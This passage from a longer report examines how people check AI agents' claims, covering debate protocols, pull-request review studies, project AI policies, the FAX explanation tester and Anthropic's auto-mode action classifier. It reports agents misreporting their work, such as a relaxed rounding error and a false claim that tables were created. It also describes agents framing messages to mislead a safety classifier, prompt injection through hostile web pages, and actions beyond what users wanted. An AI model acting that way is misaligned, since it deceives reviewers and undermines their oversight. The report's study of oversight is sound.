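A critic can win only by finding the flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) report that, in debates they ran between people, the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call these obfuscated arguments. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater can run a quick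 test that shows the number has factors, so she knows one of the claims is false. But she can't tell which one, because a reliable way of telling would let her factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could see that finding factors is much harder than running the test. The physics questions they used were more troubling because, as far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every one. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, some of the subclaims are probably false, but even the debater doesn't know which.

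Honest arguments can look the same as dishonest ones. One honest argument had around 30 parts, less than half of it was written out, and an error in any one of many of its parts could have ruined it. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one side say it is probably sound and the other say it probably has a flaw somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for flaws, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. A judge might check 20 random steps of a 1,000-step argument. If a single flawed step makes the argument wrong, she has a 2% chance of finding it. If it takes at least 200 flawed steps to make the argument wrong, and it is wrong, she has about a 99% chance of finding at least one of them.

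### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, a prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

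Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that one of his estimates is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. She gains nothing on average, so Bob has rejected her conclusion without finding the false subclaim.

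A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. Alice would then win every bet, but only 0.1 each time, although Bob was completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol compensates by raising the stakes from round to round, and this protects Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

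whenever no subclaim's probability is off by more than *ε*. A claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, has a *ρ* of 4. A conclusion that needs all ten subclaims has a *ρ* of 10, and one that needs all 1,000 has a *ρ* of 1,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if her argument is stable and she can answer its subclaims correctly. They also prove that Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has, even if her argument is unstable. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

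The protocol therefore rejects some true claims for the sake of safety. If Alice knows only an unstable argument for a correct answer, she loses. Applied to code, this would push her to supply enough tests that her case doesn't depend on any one of them. The agent in the running example argued from a chain of steps, and one broken step left the server without tables.

Training also takes more debates as arguments become less stable. With *d* rounds, developers may need on the order of *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> debates before they see a useful difference in rewards. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if *ρ* is 4 and 100,000 if it is 10. Increasing the number of subclaims per round from five to ten raises the theorem's limit on Bob's computation by a factor of about 65,000.

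The guarantees are averages over many questions, so they can't certify any single explanation. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol meant to overcome some of these limitations, but the protocol handles the same class of stable problems. In prover-estimator debate, a person still judges the last claim. If she always makes the same mistake about some kind of claim, training could teach the debaters to steer towards claims of that kind.

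## Who pays for the checking, and can the cost be moved off the human reviewer?

Prover-estimator debate would leave a person only one small claim to judge. Reviewers of coding agents' work currently have much more to do. They usually get a pull request with a written description, and if the description is vague, they have to work out for themselves what the change is for.

### Do better descriptions save reviewers time?

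*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. It measured the length of each description, counted features such as headings, lists and polite phrases, and looked at how people responded. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers a second sample of 9,428 pull requests from the same five agents in popular Python projects.

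| Agent | Merged, first sample | Median time until merged or closed | Merged, Python sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | About 1 minute | 90% |
| Cursor | 65% | 54 minutes | 54% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 2 hours | 76% |
| Devin | 54% | 9 hours | 38% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 13 hours | 69% |

The Python sample leaves out pull requests that were still open, which raises its rates.

Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists, and in the first sample it had the highest merge rate and the shortest completion time. Copilot wrote long descriptions with many code blocks, received the most comments per pull request and had the lowest merge rate. A developer might conclude that clear headings save reviewers time.

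Watanabe and colleagues point out that these are only correlations. Codex also made smaller changes, and the agents may have worked on different kinds of task in projects with different customs. Since the study compares just five agents, anything else that sets Codex apart could explain its results. Half of Codex's pull requests reached a decision within about 72 seconds, which is too little time to read 300 words. Many of the people who merged them had probably seen the work already or barely looked at it.

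The Python sample also casts doubt on the idea that writing style largely decided whether a pull request succeeded, because the ranking of agents should then have changed less. Codex is still first, but Cursor falls from second to fourth and Copilot rises from last to third. Style also seems to have had little to do with how soon people responded, since the choice of agent accounted for only about 2% of the variation in time to first comment. Cursor's descriptions were notably polite, yet they drew the highest share of negative comments.

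### The work an author leaves undone

Reviewers say that poor descriptions take up their time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of reviewing code. The most common reason they gave for postponing or skipping an AI-written pull request was a vague or generic AI-written description, chosen by 65%. Very large changes and missing tests were each chosen by 51%.

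The survey also asked about refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Among respondents, 52% said they would probably accept a person's refactoring without further explanation if the automated tests passed, but only 20% said this about an AI's. Tests can easily miss a small change in behaviour, so a reviewer has to rely partly on the author's word that nothing changed. The true gap may be smaller, because the question about people always came first and the AI question put more emphasis on the need for an explanation.

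Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when a pull request looks complete but leaves its purpose, scope, testing or ownership unclear. One respondent called it unfair if AI "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

The best available measurement of the extra discussion is much smaller. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. If every round took the same time, an hour of discussion would become 67 minutes. But counting rounds leaves out the time a reviewer spends reading before she comments, and a reviewer who gives up on a vague pull request adds no rounds.

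Sometimes no human checks the agent's work at all. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests.

Whether that is good news depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had invoked the agent. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she counts as the author. The records also don't show how carefully anyone looked. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more and commented less over time, and that could be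 true of these projects.

In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang draw on an industry panel and conversations with organisations to describe similar pressure outside software. An employee with no expertise in a subject can use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes. An expert then spends hours correcting it before signing it off. They estimate that the author of a draft used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that those shares have now reversed.

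The reversal can happen without reviewers working longer on each report. Suppose a report used to take ten hours, eight for the author and two for the reviewer. If the author now spends half an hour and the reviewer still spends two hours, the reviewer's share rises from 20% to 80%. The reviewer is worse off because she also has to repair the draft, and because more drafts arrive. Tate and Yang report that reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they can't keep up. Some experts leave, and less experienced colleagues who trust AI more may take over signing off on reports.

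*AI Debt* (2026), a conceptual preprint, extends the idea to judges, teachers and clients who receive unchecked AI text. It describes a debt that one person creates and another often has to clear. One obvious remedy is to make the person who creates the debt clear more of it.

### Making the author do more of the checking

Open-source projects have started to write rules on AI contributions. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 of these policies. About 83% permit or encourage AI for writing code, but 67% require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the change. Almost half require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

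Disclosing that an AI helped with a change does little to reduce the reviewer's work, because she still has to check whether the description is true. It also gives honest contributors a reason to stay quiet. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation for all eight kinds of change they considered, including documentation. The Deno project promises no penalty for using AI but rejects pull requests if maintainers suspect that a contributor has hidden it. Projects also disagree on the format for disclosure. RustPython asks for the AI tool to be named in each commit message, while Requests, another Python project, tells contributors to remove any line that credits an AI as co-author.

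Rules that require evidence are more promising. One project revised its policy to require proof that AI-assisted changes work. A third of the usable suggestions in the survey were for evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for undoing a change to a database. In the running example, requiring the server's output after a restart would have exposed the missing tables before anyone read the agent's account. The rule would not have caught the relaxed rounding error, since that agent had a genuine passing test to attach. An agent can also make up a test result as easily as it can write a description, so the evidence is most useful when the project's own software produces it.

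In a survey, 82% of respondents rated professional responses to feedback as highly influential on the credibility of a newcomer's pull request, compared with 23% for an active profile. It is hard to reply well without understanding the change, but an agent can write the replies too. About 28% of the policies try to keep people's replies informative by forbidding AI-written comments and discussion. Maintainers may struggle to enforce this because they first have to recognise AI-written text.

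Projects can limit the time reviewers spend checking by limiting submissions. Kilo Code, for instance, asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at once. This gives a contributor a reason to check her work before submitting it, since a bad pull request takes up one of her three places. Few projects have set a limit, though. Of the 188 countermeasures in the policies, 48% involve closing poor pull requests with little or no review, and 21% involve banning or blocking users.

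Closing a pull request because it looks AI-written saves a maintainer a lot of time, but it can mean rejecting sound work. This harms honest newcomers, who have no reputation to protect them. Only 13% of survey respondents said they would close a suspected low-effort pull request from a newcomer because it appeared to be unmodified AI output, while 56% said they would first ask the contributor to show that they understood the change. But respondents may have wanted to sound fair, and maintainers with a long queue may be less patient.

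There is little evidence on whether the rules work. Hora and colleagues leave the effects of the countermeasures to future research. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which projects that adopted AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. This was an association, so the policies may not have caused the difference, and richer discussion could mean that reviewers did more work. Neither more disclosure nor richer discussion shows that reviewers saved time or caught more errors.

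### Testing claims before a person reads them

Software could do some of the checking before an explanation reaches anyone. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, present FAX, a method for testing what a language model writes about another AI model. Suppose the other model plays a survival game and the language model has drafted an explanation of one of its moves. FAX takes these steps:

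1. It splits the draft into claims that are specific enough to test.
2. It records the evidence for each claim and marks the claims that rest on unreliable tools or the language model's own assumptions.
3. It plans up to three tests for each marked claim, preferably tests that could prove the claim wrong.
4. It runs the tests on the game-playing model and labels each claim corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
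5. It writes the final explanation, which can keep the corroborated claims. It removes or rewrites refuted claims, and leaves out inconclusive ones or marks them as uncertain.

For example, a draft might claim that the model made a stone pickaxe so that it could gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and run the model again. If the model still makes the pickaxe, the claim is probably wrong.

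The researchers tested FAX on 41 questions about three game-playing models. To score each explanation, they had a language model use it to predict what the game-playing model would do in five altered situations. They then ran the game-playing model to see which predictions were right.

| Method | Correct predictions | Fluency (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with no tools | 14% | 0.99 |
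| FAX without testing the claims | 17% | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection on the draft in place of tests | 18% | 0.96 |
| FAX | 46% | 0.97 |

Asking the language model to reconsider its draft barely helped, so the improvement came from the tests. Every method in the table produced about equally fluent explanations, so a reader would have had little chance of picking out the better ones by their fluency.

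The 46% isn't the share of statements that were true. The predictions came from the explanations, so an explanation that made a few simple claims could get easier tests. FAX also showed no advantage over the plain language model on three familiar datasets, including one about diabetes, where it scored 0.70 and the plain model 0.74. The plain model could apparently guess a good deal from general knowledge.

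FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 without the tests. Even if all the extra tokens cost $20 per million, the price of Opus 5.5's output, they would add about 48 cents per question. FAX would therefore be worth running if it saved a $60-an-hour reviewer half a minute per question.

Nobody knows whether it would save the reviewer any work, because the study had no human readers. Kim, Mun and colleagues also warn that people may relax their oversight when they see the word "verified". This worry is reasonable, because the green ticks in the linked checklist described earlier may have made people more confident in wrong outputs.

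FAX would need changes before it could check an agent's account of its own work. Software can check the claim "All tests pass" by running the tests, but it has no similar way to check the claim that the agent chose the simplest repair. FAX also checks only the claims in the draft, so it wouldn't find an omission.

Removing a refuted claim could even create one, as deleting the false claim about tooltips would have. In the running example, it would be more useful to show the developer both the claim that the tables now exist and the errors from a restart.

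### Judging the action without the explanation

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated classifier that decides, in place of the user, whether to allow an action, without reading the agent's explanation. The classifier sees the user's messages and the commands the agent is trying to run. The surrounding software removes the agent's own messages and anything its tools have returned, such as web pages and files.

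Anthropic withholds the agent's messages because they could lead the classifier to make a bad decision. For example, an agent about to delete something might write that the user had already approved the deletion, or that the item belonged to the agent. Anthropic withholds the tool results because a hostile web page could contain instructions meant to hijack the agent or the classifier.

Anthropic also tried showing the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, which made it worse at catching real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the classifier. The reported comparison added both kinds of text at once, so the agent's explanations may not have caused all of the decline. When the classifier saw only the commands, it missed the fewest overreaching actions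 but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the model evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
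| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With both stages, the classifier was about 200 times as likely to block an overreaching action as an ordinary one. That easily counts as meaningful review, and it fits the experiment in which the classifier blocked most of the dangerous commands that human testers had approved. False alarms also take little of the user's time, because the agent usually tries another approach. In an interactive session, the software prompts the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

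The 17% is uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. The test therefore leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might say "clean up the PR" and the agent might overwrite the branch's history, which the user probably didn't have in mind. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It says the classifier isn't a substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

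The classifier also doesn't check whether the work is right. Edits to files inside the project skip it because the user can review them later, so it would not have screened the edit that relaxed the rounding error or the one that failed to create the tables. It can spare a developer hundreds of approval prompts, but she still has to check the self-report.

### Who checks the checker?

An automated checker makes mistakes, so someone has to check it too, but this should take less work than reading every explanation. A company can plant known errors, count how many the checker finds, and rely on the result for many sessions. But it has to repeat the test whenever the checker or the agent changes, and a checker that does well on dangerous commands may do badly on false claims. For example, the language model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to judge agents' claims agreed with them only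 slightly more often than chance.

Companies also shouldn't be the only ones to test their own checkers. Outside testers have reported failures of such checkers. Random audits would help if they were frequent enough and the penalty large enough.

A checker may also share the agent's blind spots. Suppose an agent gets 30 of 1,000 actions wrong and a checker misses 17% of errors. If the misses are unrelated to what was difficult for the agent, about five errors get through. Now suppose ten of the 30 errors come from a false assumption that the checker shares, so it misses all ten, and it misses 17% of the other 20. Then about 13 errors get through.

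Many current arrangements are prone to this problem. Zhong and colleagues found that 94% of the 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed AI-written code involved an agent reviewing its own work. In the running example, a second copy of the agent could easily read the same routine and also conclude that it creates tables. Restarting the server is a better check because the result doesn't depend on any model's interpretation of the code.

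Checkers can also return some of the work to people. In the same study, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by human reviewers. At those rates, a developer who read every suggestion would read about six from AI reviewers for each one she used, compared with fewer than two from human reviewers. Some of the unused suggestions may have been good, but she would still have to read them to find out. A checker that only blocks an action or runs a test gives her much less to read.

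Even a perfect checker would need a person to define what is acceptable. A test can show that a payment is within a dollar of the right amount, but someone who knows the business has to decide whether that is close enough. She doesn't have to decide again for every message. Anthropic's classifier lets users define which systems count as trusted and which kinds of action to block. A developer could similarly write a rule that any change to the permitted rounding error needs her approval. Software could then find the edit in the log, even if the agent didn't mention it, and show her the changed line.
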